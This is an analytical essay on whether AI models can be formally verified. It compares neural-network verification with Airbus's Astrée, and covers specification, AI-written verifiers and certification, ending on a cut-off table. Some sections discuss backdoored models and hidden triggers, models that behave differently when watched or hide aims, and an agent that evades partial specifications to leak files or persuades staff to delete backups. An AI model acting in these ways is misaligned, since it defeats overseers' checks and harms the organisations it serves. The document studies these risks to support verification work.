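Developers may adopt some restrictions for reasons other than verification. Newhouse and colleagues note that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, limits the query and key weights when training models with a trillion parameters, because attention scores otherwise grow until training becomes unstable. Their own constrained models trained stably without the usual safeguards, and the smaller internal values might allow lower-precision arithmetic, which would take less compute. If these smoother models were cheaper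 to train, developers would adopt them even if they didn't care about proofs. But limits that allow successful training may be far too loose to yield a useful certificate.

Restrictions are also easier to accept in a small model with one job. The safeNLP benchmark proposal suggests using verified classifiers to screen what reaches a larger language model. A developer could make such a filter highly analysable and leave the main model unrestricted. But a proof about the filter would not cover the language model that turns text into the filter's input.

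### Measuring the price

To find out whether analysable models need too much extra computing, researchers could train pairs of language models with 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters. One model in each pair would be ordinary. The other would have a fixed, useful guarantee, for example that changing up to five characters in a part of the prompt it should ignore cannot affect whether it refuses. The researchers would then measure how much more computing the second model needed to match the first on ordinary tasks. They would have to tune both models equally well, on data separate from the final test, and report the whole trade-off between capability and strength of guarantee.

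If analysable design took about twice the computing at every model size, developers could plausibly accept the increase, and regulators could plausibly require such design for some uses. If the factor grew with size, or if no amount of computing closed the gap, analysable design would probably remain limited to filters, controllers and other small networks.

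## Whether alignment properties can be written down formally

A verifier needs a formal statement to prove, even if the model is easy to analyse. Astrée's developers didn't have to invent one, because the C standard defines which operations are errors. A division a/b requires that b isn't zero, and an array access t[i] requires that i is a valid position in t. A program with 100,000 such operations has 100,000 conditions, and an analyser can collect them without knowing that the program controls an aeroplane.

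Networks get very little this way. Weighted sums and ReLUs produce an answer for every input, so the only run-time errors left are numerical ones, such as an overflow or a division by zero in a normalisation step. A model that lied to every user could be free of both. For anything more, a person has to define what the network should do. Here are eight properties, roughly in order of how hard that is:

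| Property | What somebody must define | Largest case so far |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | A radius | An image classifier with 2 billion parameters |
| Input-output rules | Ranges for named quantities | Collision-avoidance networks with 13,000 parameters |
| Safe control | Equations for the surroundings | Controllers with up to 1,000 neurons |
| Agreement between runs | Which inputs should match | One circuit in a GPT-2-sized model, on 1,280 prompts |
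| No hidden trigger | The forms a trigger can take | Classifiers of handwritten digits |
| No harmful output | "Harmful" | Single prompts, for models with up to 70 billion parameters |
| Honesty | "Asserts" and "believes" | None |
| No hidden aims | "Aim" | None |

### Rules about numbers

Local robustness applies to any network, and the user supplies only a point and a radius. It takes almost as little work to specify as Astrée's conditions, but a guarantee that an answer is stable does not ensure that the answer is correct.

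The ACAS Xu networks, which advise pilots on avoiding collisions, have rules about which advice is correct. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft, and gives one of five pieces of advice. The engineers who designed the software wrote the rules, of which Cordeiro and colleagues count nine. One rule forbids advising "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. It consists of a range for each measurement and one forbidden answer. The engineers could write this because every input was a physical quantity they already understood. Several verifiers can now answer all the competition's questions about these networks. But each rule covers a single piece of advice, and a series of individually sensible instructions could still end in a collision.

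### A controller and its surroundings

To prove that two aircraft stay apart, a verifier also needs equations for how they move. If x(t) is the state of the whole system at time t, N is the network and F describes the physics, the property becomes

for all x(0) in X₀ and all t ≤ T, x(t) is safe, where dx/dt = F(x, N(x)).

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of an annual competition on such problems, with four tools and 12 benchmarks. In the cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead brakes and the controller must keep a distance of at least 10 + 1.4v for five seconds, where v is the speed of the controlled car. All four tools proved that it does, the slowest in just over three seconds, though one tool modelled the controller slightly differently.

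None of the tools could prove that a spacecraft obeys its speed limit while docking, although it obeyed the limit in simulations. The limit depends on the distance to the other craft, which makes the boundary between safe and unsafe states a curved surface. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to this curve, since the controller and the physics are fairly simple. So a property can be easy to write down but hard to verify because of its shape. The tools proved and refuted essentially the same properties in 2026 as in 2025.

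A specification can also be wrong. In the competition's collision-avoidance benchmark, an aircraft descends towards another 129 to 133 feet below it. The vertical gap must stay above 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second steps, whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses. The tools checked a simpler version in which the pilot's strategy was fixed. When the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, they proved the property for descents of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and refuted it for 25.5 and 28.5.

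However, no network could have passed the last two cases. The strongest climb the benchmark allows is a third of gravity, or 10.73 feet per second squared. If the aircraft starts 129 feet above the other one and descends at 25.5 feet per second, the gap after two seconds is at most

129 − 2 × 25.5 + ½ × 10.73 × 2² ≈ 99.5 feet.

The refutations are correct, but they reflect the starting conditions rather than the quality of the network's advice. Someone has to notice this, which is much easier with one line of physics than with a page of rules about conversation. No equations like these exist for an AI that talks to people, so this kind of proof would need the world models that guaranteed safe AI relies on.

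### Comparing runs and networks

Some alignment properties compare two runs of the same model. For example, a model should treat a dangerous request x the same way with and without a hint h that evaluators are watching:

for all x in X, refuses(f(x)) = refuses(f(x + h)).

Until this year, the standard format for verification problems, VNN-LIB, couldn't express even the numerical version of such a property, because it assumed one network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers got around this by merging several copies of a network into one file. Verifiers then couldn't share bounds between the copies, and the merged file wasn't the one anyone would deploy.

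Version 2.0 lets a user declare several networks, state that two of them are identical, and refer to values in hidden layers. It also records a network's number type, so a specification can make clear whether a proof must cover rounded arithmetic. According to Ladner and colleagues, every benchmark in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 used the new format, although some tools switched to the old one when a benchmark included features they didn't support.

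The new format still allows only arithmetic and comparisons on individual numbers, joined by "and" and "or". It has no symbol for "refuses", so a user would have to express refusal in numbers, for instance by requiring that the first token of a refusal score higher than every other token. A model could meet that requirement and still comply after beginning with a refusal.

A formal requirement can be too strict even when everything in it is numerical. For example, we might require that no small change to any image changes its label. A long series of small changes can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a lorry, so both pictures must have the same label. The same reasoning applies to any two images, so only a network that gives every image the same label meets the requirement. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a more sensible version that allows the label to change close to the boundary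 between two labels.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network give an attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger is present. If D is a set of possible triggers, the network has no backdoor with success rate p when

there is no trigger d in D and label t such that f(x + d) = t for at least a share p of inputs x.

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) combines random sampling with abstract interpretation to prove that classifiers of handwritten digits have no backdoors with triggers of limited size. The method verified most of the clean networks and found working triggers in networks that had backdoors.

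Sampling helps because a backdoor has to work on many images. A trigger with a 90% success rate works on every image in a random group of five 59% of the time. If a verifier proves for ten such groups that no trigger works on the whole group, then either no trigger with that success rate exists or the sampling produced a result with a probability of less than one in 7,000.

For language models, D is hard to describe. A trigger could be a phrase, a date, a topic or a style of writing, and a proof about short phrases wouldn't rule out the others. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that an attacker can plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient verifier can approve most clean networks and reject every backdoored one, because it could then be used to detect these backdoors.

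### Every prompt of up to 20 tokens

The most obvious safety property for a language model is that it never produces anything harmful:

for all prompts x of up to n tokens and all possible replies y, harmful(x, y) is false.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and n = 20, which is only about 15 words, the number of prompts of full length is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that any sound verifier that treats the model as a black box must, in the worst case, try every prompt. At a billion prompts a second, this would take about 3 × 10⁷⁷ years. Prompts shorter than the maximum length add only about 0.002% to the number of full-length prompts.

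But the number of inputs can't be the main obstacle. If every value in a small colour image may move up or down by one brightness level, there are up to 3³⁰⁷² ≈ 10¹⁴⁶⁶ possible images. Verifiers can often handle all of them at once because the images fill a small box on which the network behaves almost like a simple formula. Tokens aren't ordered like brightness levels, so tokens 100 and 101 in the vocabulary may have nothing in common. A verifier could draw a box around the internal vectors of all 50,000 tokens, which would be sound, but almost no point in that box would correspond to any text, so the bounds would probably be useless.

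Agarwal and colleagues conclude that verification is tractable only if the input set has a symbolic description, such as a grammar. A description alone isn't enough, because "all prompts of up to 20 tokens" has a very short one and verification over that set is still intractable. Many sets that matter more, such as "requests for help with a cyberattack", have no formal description.

The word "never" is also too strong. A language model's final step gives every token a probability above zero, so under ordinary sampling the model could produce any reply, including harmful ones. A realistic specification would limit the probability of a harmful reply to some small δ.

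That still leaves "harmful" undefined. Whether a reply is harmful often depends on what happens after someone reads it. Advice to take two tablets may cure one person and kill another, even though the text is the same. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as the difference between a rule about outputs and a rule about outcomes. They add that "harm" is vague, so people will disagree about some cases even when they know all the facts.

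### Honesty and hidden aims

Honesty doesn't depend on consequences, but it does depend on what the speaker believes. A natural definition is

for all x and all statements s, if the model asserts s then it believes s.

Two models could give the same answers to every question even if one was mistaken and the other was lying, and no rule about inputs and outputs could distinguish them. Requiring every statement to be true would avoid having to specify what a model believes, but it would need a formal account of the facts and would count every honest mistake as a violation.

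With access to hidden layers, VNN-LIB 2.0 could express a substitute. Suppose researchers found a direction w in a model's internal values h(x) that seemed to indicate whether the model considers a statement true. They could then try to prove that

for all x in X, the model answers "yes" exactly when w · h(x) > 0.

This is ordinary arithmetic, and a proof of it would be interesting. But the proof would be about w, so researchers would need separate evidence that w measures belief for every input in X. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black-box model.

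Hidden aims are even harder to specify formally, because the concern is why a model behaves well. A model that aims to help and one that behaves well only until it can pursue a different aim may act identically in every situation anyone has thought to describe. A specification could require the model to act the same way whether or not it is being watched, but many signs could reveal that it is being watched, and a proof would cover only the signs listed in the specification.

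In principle, a complete specification of behaviour would make a system's aims irrelevant, because an aim that changed no output in any possible situation could do no harm. People worry about aims because their specifications omit some situations, so any progress on describing inputs and outcomes would also make hidden aims less dangerous.

### Bounds for one prompt at a time

Several groups fix a single prompt to avoid the problem of describing inputs. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) turns the possible continuations of one prompt into a branching diagram with a probability on each branch. A standard tool called a model checker then computes the probability that the text ever has some property, which the user defines with a scoring function such as a count of male and female words.

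The diagram stays small because it includes only the most likely tokens at each step, for example enough to cover 90% of the probability, and sends the rest to a dead end. After 20 tokens, it might cover only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the model's possible replies. A computed probability of zero would apply only to that 12%.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes bounds on the probability that a model's reply is acceptable. Its verifier always extends the most probable unfinished reply and passes finished replies to an oracle, which is any fixed test of whether a reply is acceptable. If the acceptable replies found so far have a total probability of 0.70 and the unacceptable ones 0.05, the true probability of an acceptable reply lies between 0.70 and 0.95, because the unexplored 0.25 could be entirely unacceptable or entirely acceptable. These bounds are sound no matter when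 the search stops.

They tested models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaks of private information, insecure code and toxic text. With the same budget, their verifier proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts to be risky as a sound method based on sampling did. They also sampled from a collection of adversarial instructions wrapped around the same requests, and found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of that collection was risky for every model and task.

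So sound statements about very large models already exist. The method only has to run the model, so it avoids the loss of precision that defeats bound propagation. But its results don't cover all prompts, and it is better suited to proving danger than safety. Proving a prompt dangerous only requires finding enough bad replies, while proving it safe requires accounting for nearly all the probability, which is divided among a huge number of possible replies when replies are long. If the most likely token always has a probability of 90%, the most likely 100-token reply has a probability of about 0.003%.

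In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search directly for harmful replies, using the model's internal numerical values as a guide. They obtain only lower bounds on the probability of harm, so their method cannot show that a model is safe. In three of their experiments, a reply counted as harmful if it contained any of three forbidden terms. This test is formal, but it would count a warning that mentioned one of the terms as harmful and miss a harmful reply that used other words.

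### A second network as judge

A better oracle might be another network, J, that has learned to recognise harm. The specification then becomes

for all x in X, J(f(x)) ≤ c,

where J gives a higher score to more harmful replies. This is formally unobjectionable, because J and f together are just a larger network. Dalrymple and colleagues put a specification that an AI interprets from ordinary language at level 2 on their scale from 0 to 7, and one written in logic that uses networks for a few human concepts at level 4.

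The proof would establish that J never flags the model's reply to any prompt. If J misses 1% of harmful replies, the model could give any of those replies and still satisfy the property. If J flags even one of the model's harmless replies, the property is false and can't be proved, even if the model is perfectly safe.

Training can make this worse. Suppose a model gives 1,000 harmful replies in every million, and J catches 990 of them. A developer who uses J only as a filter can expect about 10 to get through. If the developer trains the model until J flags nothing, the model may learn to produce the kind of harmful reply that J misses, and the estimate of 10 no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues cite this effect, known as Goodhart's law, as a reason specifications for capable AI may need to be very accurate. Hatfield-Dodds's objection that such methods only move the problem applies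 fully here, since someone has to show that J is right.

### Specifications written by language models

If writing specifications is mostly a matter of labour, AI could do much of it. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models write specifications for 164 short programming problems. Each model received a description and a correct program, and had to write a formal condition that accepts all correct outputs and no others.

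A specification can easily accept too much. If it only requires a sorting program's output to be in order, it will accept an empty list, so it must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Yang and colleagues therefore tested each specification on an average of 756 correct examples and 10 incorrect ones per problem. An AI prover had to show that the specification accepted every correct example, and the specification failed if the prover could show that it accepted an incorrect one.

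| Model that wrote the specifications | Valid syntax | Passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.5% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.9% | 1.2% |

These figures probably understate the models' ability to write specifications. The same prover could show that expert-written specifications accepted all the correct examples for only 50 of the 164 problems (30.5%), compared with 46 for the best model's specifications. A failure may therefore mean that the prover was too weak, not that the specification was wrong. The newest of these models also date from late 2025, and current ones are much better at formal proofs.

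More capable models will probably make this problem easy for ordinary programs, but it's less clear how much they will help with harm or honesty. In these tests the models had a correct program to describe and examples with undisputed answers, whereas nobody has a correct program for harmlessness. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a more promising use, in which an AI generates cases where two proposed specifications disagree. Having people choose between the two verdicts could expose many mistakes, but only in cases they can judge.

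### Can partial specifications exclude serious failures?

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a specification doesn't have to be complete to be useful. It can cover only some dangers or be deliberately too strict. It can also apply to a whole system when nobody can specify one of its parts. For example, engineers can define a safe distance between cars without defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian. The easier targets they list include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. Astrée's specification was also partial, since a program with no run-time errors can still crash a plane.

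The reply holds up well for some failures and badly for others. An agent that deletes a company's backups has to issue one of a limited number of commands, so a short list of forbidden commands can cover that failure. An agent that writes C code with a memory error violates the C standard, so the standard can serve as a specification for the model's output, as it did for the programs Astrée checked. But an agent that talks an employee into deleting the backups issues no forbidden command and writes no faulty code, and its messages break no obvious rule.

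Partial specifications are much more useful against accidents than against a capable model with hidden aims. Suppose an agent could leak a file in ten equally likely ways, and a specification rules out nine of them. This prevents 90% of accidental leaks, but an agent that is trying to leak the file can look for the tenth way, and the specification may barely slow it down. The exception is a specification that covers a step every route to the harm requires.

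Even a simple rule must be worded carefully. "The model never outputs the command that switches off monitoring" is false of any helpful model, because a user can ask it to repeat the command. The rule has to concern commands that the agent submits for execution. One could then try to prove that for every prompt of up to 1,000 words, the agent's most likely next action is never one of 50 listed commands. A proof of this for a deployed model could satisfy the forecasting question without defining harm, honesty or aims. The main obstacle to such a proof is the precision of the verifier. Proving that a model is aligned in any fuller sense is difficult mainly because it is hard to state formally what that means.

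### A contest over loopholes

A contest between two teams could show how well alignment properties can be specified formally. One team would write formal specifications for, say, 20 properties. The other would have several months to produce behaviour that satisfied a specification but that independent judges, who hadn't seen the specification, considered a clear violation of the property. The second team could search by hand, use AI, or train models against the specification. The organisers would also measure how much good behaviour each specification rejected, so that the first team couldn't win by forbidding everything. After each round, the first team would repair its specifications.

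If the second team rarely found loopholes after a few rounds, and the specifications still accepted at least 95% of good behaviour, sceptics would have to concede that the property could be written down well enough to be worth proving. If the team kept finding serious loopholes at the same rate, better verifiers wouldn't help much with that property.

Honesty would need a different test, because judges can't see what a model believes. Researchers could train some models to contradict what they have learned, and others to be sincerely mistaken about the same things. A proposed definition of belief would have to distinguish the two groups, including for models and subjects its designers never examined.

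## Whether AI labour changes the rate of progress

Once someone has written a property down, a verifier still has to be precise enough to prove it. Eight researchers gave Astrée its precision by spending two years tracing alarms and designing abstract domains by hand. A forecast based on that pace assumes people will keep doing this work at about the same speed. But AI systems can now do part of it, and network verification already has two good examples.

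### A verifier written in two months

Vibecheck came second in VNN-COMP 2026. Its developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code under their direction. Ladner and colleagues report that Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. It scored 2,278.6 points and solved 3,108 instances, compared with 2,344.0 points and 3,164 instances for α,β-CROWN. The α,β-CROWN team began work in 2020, according to Illinois ECE's *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, so vibecheck came within 3% of the score of a tool developed over six years.

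That comparison flatters the AI, because the α,β-CROWN team had to invent many of its methods and vibecheck could reuse them. Vibecheck combines:

- bound propagation, with slopes tuned in the style of α-CROWN
- zonotopes and star sets, two kinds of shape that keep track of how neurons depend on shared inputs
- mixed-integer programming, which hands the on-or-off choices of the ReLUs to a general-purpose solver
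- branch and bound on a GPU

These were all known techniques, though Bak and Wehbe describe their version of branch and bound as "maybe new". Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools still use the same class of method as in 2025.

Bak is also an expert who helps organise the competition and wrote an earlier verifier, nnenum. His group entered nnenum again in 2026, and it came eleventh with 1,378 instances solved, though it ran without a GPU and attempted only about half the benchmarks. Vibecheck therefore shows what AI can do for a specialist, and someone new to the field might have achieved much less with the same help.

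The organisers recorded no incorrect answers from vibecheck and one from α,β-CROWN. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because they can confirm a counterexample by running the network but catch a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Beyond that check, vibecheck's 1,947 proofs depend on AI-written code being correct. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require verifiers to output proofs that can be checked separately. It would then matter much less who or what wrote the verifier.

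### Abstract operations designed by language models

Vibecheck mostly reuses abstractions that people designed. Gu, Singh and Singh (2026), in *SAIL*, had language models design new ones. For each kind of step in a network, a verifier needs an abstract operation, a rule that turns bounds on the step's input into bounds on its output. DeepPoly's two lines around a ReLU are an example. SAIL searches for such rules as follows:

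1. A language model reads a description of the step and the abstract domain, along with two worked examples, and proposes several operations.
2. A parser looks for errors such as undefined names, and a second model tries to repair them.
3. A solver tries to prove that each operation is sound for every possible input. The search ends if it succeeds.
4. If it fails, it returns counterexamples. A cost function measures how far the true outputs fall outside the proposed bounds, and the proposal with the lowest cost goes into the next prompt, together with its counterexamples.

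One of the steps was HardSigmoid, a function that is 0 up to x = −3, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 3, and stays there. By the researchers' account, nobody had published a DeepPoly operation for it that was sound for all inputs. Suppose x lies in [−4, 4]. An early proposal from the model Llama 4 Maverick used the line x/8 + 1/2 as both the lower and the upper bound. At x = 3 this line gives 0.875 but the true value is 1, so the upper bound is wrong by 0.125. The search eventually arrived at two separate lines. For this range, a sound pair is

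(x + 3)/7 ≤ HardSigmoid(x) ≤ (x + 4)/7.

These lines are 1/7 apart everywhere. If the search had failed, SAIL would have used the constant bounds 0 and 1, which are seven times as far apart.

Gu and colleagues also tried HardTanh, HardSwish, ELU and GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that many language models use. SAIL never needed its fallback. Where hand-designed operations already existed, SAIL's were equally precise, so its main gain was covering steps that previously had no sound operation.

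GPT-5 found a sound HardSigmoid operation without being given any counterexamples, while Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 took many more rounds. For GELU and ELU, GPT-5 needed feedback too. The solver can't handle those two functions, so although AI took over the design, the researchers had to check soundness and supply counterexamples by hand.

Gu and colleagues also prove that the search finishes if every successful round lowers the cost function by more than a fixed amount. In their HardSigmoid example, the cost function started at 0.0230 and the minimum reduction was 0.0001, which allows at most 230 such rounds. But the theorem assumes the hard part, that the model keeps finding improvements.

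SAIL also works within domains that people have already designed. The operations it found for DeepPoly bound one neuron at a time, so they can't overcome the convex relaxation barrier, however well a model chooses the linear bounds. Astrée's developers overcame a similar obstacle by replacing intervals with ellipses, and SAIL doesn't attempt that kind of change.

### Donaldson's reassessment

In November 2026, Donaldson went back to his four problems of scale and asked how much AI changes each one. He expects it to help greatly with proofs, tools and teams, but he is less sure it will help with the limits on automatic algorithms.

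Proofs suit language models because they are hard to find and easy to check. As long as the checker works, a model's wrong proofs waste only time and computing. Donaldson recently completed a sizeable proof with AI's help in Lean, a proof assistant he had never used before. He also cites growing evidence that models are good at repairing proofs after the code changes. If that continues, he thinks the 1979 argument about modified programs will be much weaker.

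AI also reduces the work of building the software that connects a verification method to real code, although Donaldson is unsure whether AI will produce durable tools or mainly prototypes. Existing tools are also becoming easier to use. SoSy-Lab's *FM Meets AI* describes an add-on that lets agents such as Claude Code choose and run more than 60 verifiers without manual setup. Donaldson expects many more people to know enough to use formal methods, but fewer to have deep expertise.

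He is doubtful about algorithms because he thinks even a clever model "cannot make the state space of a system smaller". He expects AI to help only in minor ways, for example by adjusting a solver's settings when a proof stops working, or by making new algorithms easier to try out.

Vibecheck supports his view of tools and teams, since two people and an AI nearly matched a much larger group. It is also consistent with his doubt about algorithms. It solved slightly fewer instances than α,β-CROWN, so AI labour brought a new tool up to roughly the existing limit but not beyond it. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single two-month project.

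SAIL is harder to reconcile with Donaldson's doubt, because abstract operations are part of the algorithm and language models found new ones. An AI could also come up with the kind of abstraction that made his own tool, GPUVerify, practical. That abstraction left the tool far fewer states to examine, although the kernels had as many as before.

Donaldson considers the objection that searching for proofs is also intractable in general, yet AI is good at it. He answers that writing a proof is more like programming than like solving an NP-hard problem. Designing an abstract domain also seems more like programming. His doubt therefore applies more strongly to a verifier's search through cases on one hard network than to the discovery of abstractions that shorten the search.

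### Proofs that expire

AI developers also replace their models much faster than Airbus replaces its planes. Donaldson dates the big improvement in formal proof to late 2025 and credits Claude Opus 4.5. By the following summer, Bak and Wehbe were using Opus 4.8. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-related tasks. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, so a year-long verification project would end with a proof about a model far behind the best in use.

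Astrée's developers took about ten months to adapt it to the A380. If an AI developer replaces a model after six months, a proof that takes ten months arrives too late to be useful, and one that takes three months covers half the model's time in service. If AI made both verification and model development twice as fast, the second proof would still cover only half.

Computing time matters as well as labour. On the six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, α,β-CROWN's timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing, and a developer who retrained the networks would have to verify them again.

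*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes how a verifier can save some work by reusing conflicts across related questions about the same network. A conflict is a combination of cases that the verifier has already ruled out. For example, if two neurons can't both be positive anywhere in a set of inputs, they can't both be positive in any subset of it, so the verifier can skip that case. But retraining changes the parameters, so the same two neurons might both be positive in the next version.

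SAIL's operations remain sound after retraining because their soundness doesn't depend on the network's parameters. Vibecheck also works on networks its developers have never seen. AI labour on abstractions and tools therefore stays useful when a new model comes out, while an explanation of one model's circuits may not. AI might redo such explanations quickly, but the people relying on them would still need a way to check the new ones.

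### Labour and mathematics in Astrée's history

There seems to be no published breakdown of how the Astrée team spent its time, so any division between labour and mathematics is a judgement. This one seems reasonable:

| Work | Period | Mostly |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of abstract interpretation | From 1977 | Mathematics |
| Building the first analyser | November 2001 to June 2002 | Labour |
| Tracing the A340's alarms to their causes | 2002 to 2003 | Labour |
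| Inventing the octagon and ellipse domains | By 2003 | Mathematics |
| Choosing packs, thresholds and other settings | 2002 to 2003 | Labour |
| Adapting the analyser to the A380 | January to November 2004 | Labour, with some simple new domains |

Suppose that new ideas took six of the 24 months before the A340 proof, and that AI could have done everything else ten times as fast. The other 18 months of work would have taken 1.8, and the whole project about eight, a threefold speed-up. If that work had taken no time, the project would still have taken six months, a fourfold speed-up. On these assumptions, a forecast based on Astrée's history would overestimate the time needed by a factor of three or four if AI did only the labour.

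The gain would probably be smaller for large language models, because much more of the mathematics is missing. Astrée's developers started with a theory that already handled loops, and they needed a few new domains for structures they could recognise in the code. Nobody has yet found an abstraction that stays precise through a deep transformer for a broad set of prompts. Unless AI can find one, faster programming will mainly produce more verifiers that fail on the same problems. If AI does find one, the historical rate could underestimate progress by far more than a factor of four. AI systems have recently solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so it would be rash to rule this out.

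### What AI-written verifiers do next

Two people can now build a competitive verifier in about two months, so the next few competitions will probably include more tools like vibecheck. Their results on the 77 vision-transformer properties that α,β-CROWN left unsolved would be especially informative. The organisers could keep the hardware and time limits fixed and add deeper transformers that nobody sees until the tools are final.

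If a dozen AI-written verifiers all fail to prove roughly the same properties as α,β-CROWN, Donaldson's doubt will look justified, and mathematics will be the more likely bottleneck. If some of them prove most of these properties with a new abstraction that also works on the deeper networks, Astrée's pace will no longer be a useful guide. Developers of these tools should also publish how many days of human work and computing they need to prove the same properties again after each retraining. For proofs to be useful, that number has to fall well below the time between model releases.

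## From a proof to evidence that regulators accept

Even a proof that arrives before the next model comes out changes little unless the people who decide on deployment accept it. In aviation, an authority such as EASA in Europe or the FAA in the United States has to approve a new plane before an airline can fly it, even if the plane's maker trusts the software. *Formal Methods in Aerospace* (Wiels) describes approval as a negotiation, based on published standards, that lasts throughout development and starts again for each aircraft.

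### What DO-178 asks of software

For software, that standard is DO-178. Version B dates from 1992, and version C replaced it in December 2011. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, explains that version B sets objectives for each development step but doesn't prescribe how to write the software. Engineers turn high-level requirements into low-level ones detailed enough to code from, then into source code, and then into an executable program. They must check each result against the one before it.

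People meet most of these objectives by reading and reviewing. They also test the executable program and must measure how much of the code their tests exercise. For the most critical software, the tests must meet a criterion called MC/DC by showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "a and b", three tests are enough: both true, only a true, and only b true. A decision with ten conditions can need tests for as few as 11 of its 1,024 combinations.

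This is mostly evidence about how people developed the program. Souyris and colleagues explain that the standard emphasises the process because traditional methods can't prove that a program has no errors. Verification is also expensive, and in *Formalise to automate*, Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues put it at about 70% of Airbus's avionics software costs in 2018.

### When a proof can replace a test

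Airbus began replacing tests with proofs under the old standard. From 2002, instead of testing individual C functions, it used a tool called Caveat to prove that they met their written requirements. Military Embedded Systems reports that Airbus did this for the A380.

A proof covers every input, but only for the property it concerns. A function proved to always return a number between 0 and 100 may still return the wrong number. Airbus therefore had to show the authorities that the properties it proved together described everything each function did. Proofs about source code also leave the compiler unchecked, so engineers need separate evidence that the compiled program behaves as the source code does.

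DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, turned such arguments into general rules. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, who describe the work behind it, wanted to make formal methods a recognised approach. Under DO-333, formal analysis can replace reviews and many tests if the applicant justifies the method's soundness and every assumption. Some tests on the real hardware remain compulsory. Souyris and colleagues add that these tests are useful anyway, because new aircraft often have new computers and software tests also expose hardware faults.

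*Testing or Formal Verification*, by Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, reports that replacing tests with proofs was cost-effective for the companies that tried it because it saved time whenever engineers had to repeat the work.

### Qualifying the tool

If a tool replaces work that people would otherwise have checked, someone has to check the tool. AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* describes five levels of tool qualification. The strictest applies to tools, such as code generators, that could insert an error into the most critical software, and the least strict to tools that can only miss an error.

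Much of the work of qualifying an analyser is testing. AbsInt's *Qualification Support Kit* (2025) lists what the tool must do and provides test cases for each item, along with software that runs the tests in the user's own setting. So an authority accepts a proof partly because somebody tested the program that produced it. Mathematics justifies the method, and the tests are meant to catch mistakes in the implementation.

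A tool's qualification doesn't carry over automatically from one project to another. AdaCore says it applies only to one project and one certification credit, the objective that the tool's output counts towards. Brahmi and colleagues add that it also depends on the tool's options and on the machine's processor, operating system and libraries. Three sets of options on four kinds of machine therefore make 12 contexts. Airbus built a system that detects when a tool isn't yet qualified for a context and runs the qualification tests automatically. AI developers who release a new model every few months would probably need something similar.

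### How long Astrée waited

| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | Astrée raises no alarms on the A340 program | École Normale Supérieure |
| 2009 | Airbus has three other formal tools qualified and is still validating Astrée for future use | Souyris and colleagues |
| May 2010 | AbsInt is still developing a qualification kit for Astrée | AbsInt and Astrée's designers |
| December 2011 | DO-178C and DO-333 come out | |
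| 2015 | Authorities recognise sound static analysis as a reliable method | Miné and Delmas |
| 2018 | Airbus uses Astrée industrially, but lists only other analysers as earning certification credit | Brahmi and colleagues |

More than 14 years after the A340 result, Airbus engineers still described Astrée as a tool they used "prior to certification". Other companies may have moved faster. AbsInt's *Qualification Support Kits for Astrée* reports that leading corporations have used the kits successfully under DO-178B, but gives no dates. AbsInt and Astrée's designers were still working on the kit in May 2010, so those successes came at least six and a half years after the A340 result.

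Caveat took much less time. Airbus published its first results with the tool in 1999 and was using it in development three years later. The most likely reason is that Caveat replaced unit testing, a costly task that the standard explicitly required. Engineers had dealt with run-time errors through coding rules, tests and reviews, so a credit for Astrée would have replaced less work that was easy to count.

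Adoption of CompCert, the compiler with a machine-checked proof, was also slow. Its code and proof were online by August 2008, and Airbus was still moving it into operational projects in 2018. Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi Function Computer New Generation* describes CompCert's use on ATR's regional aircraft as the first time anyone could claim certification credit from a compiler for critical avionics. A proof about a language model could face a similar delay, or a longer one if no standard provides for it.

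### Wrong answers from network verifiers

DO-333 requires a sound method, so an authority would want to know how often network verifiers are wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted wrong answers in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026. The last column gives each tool's wrong answers as a share of its correct and wrong answers combined.

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 79% |
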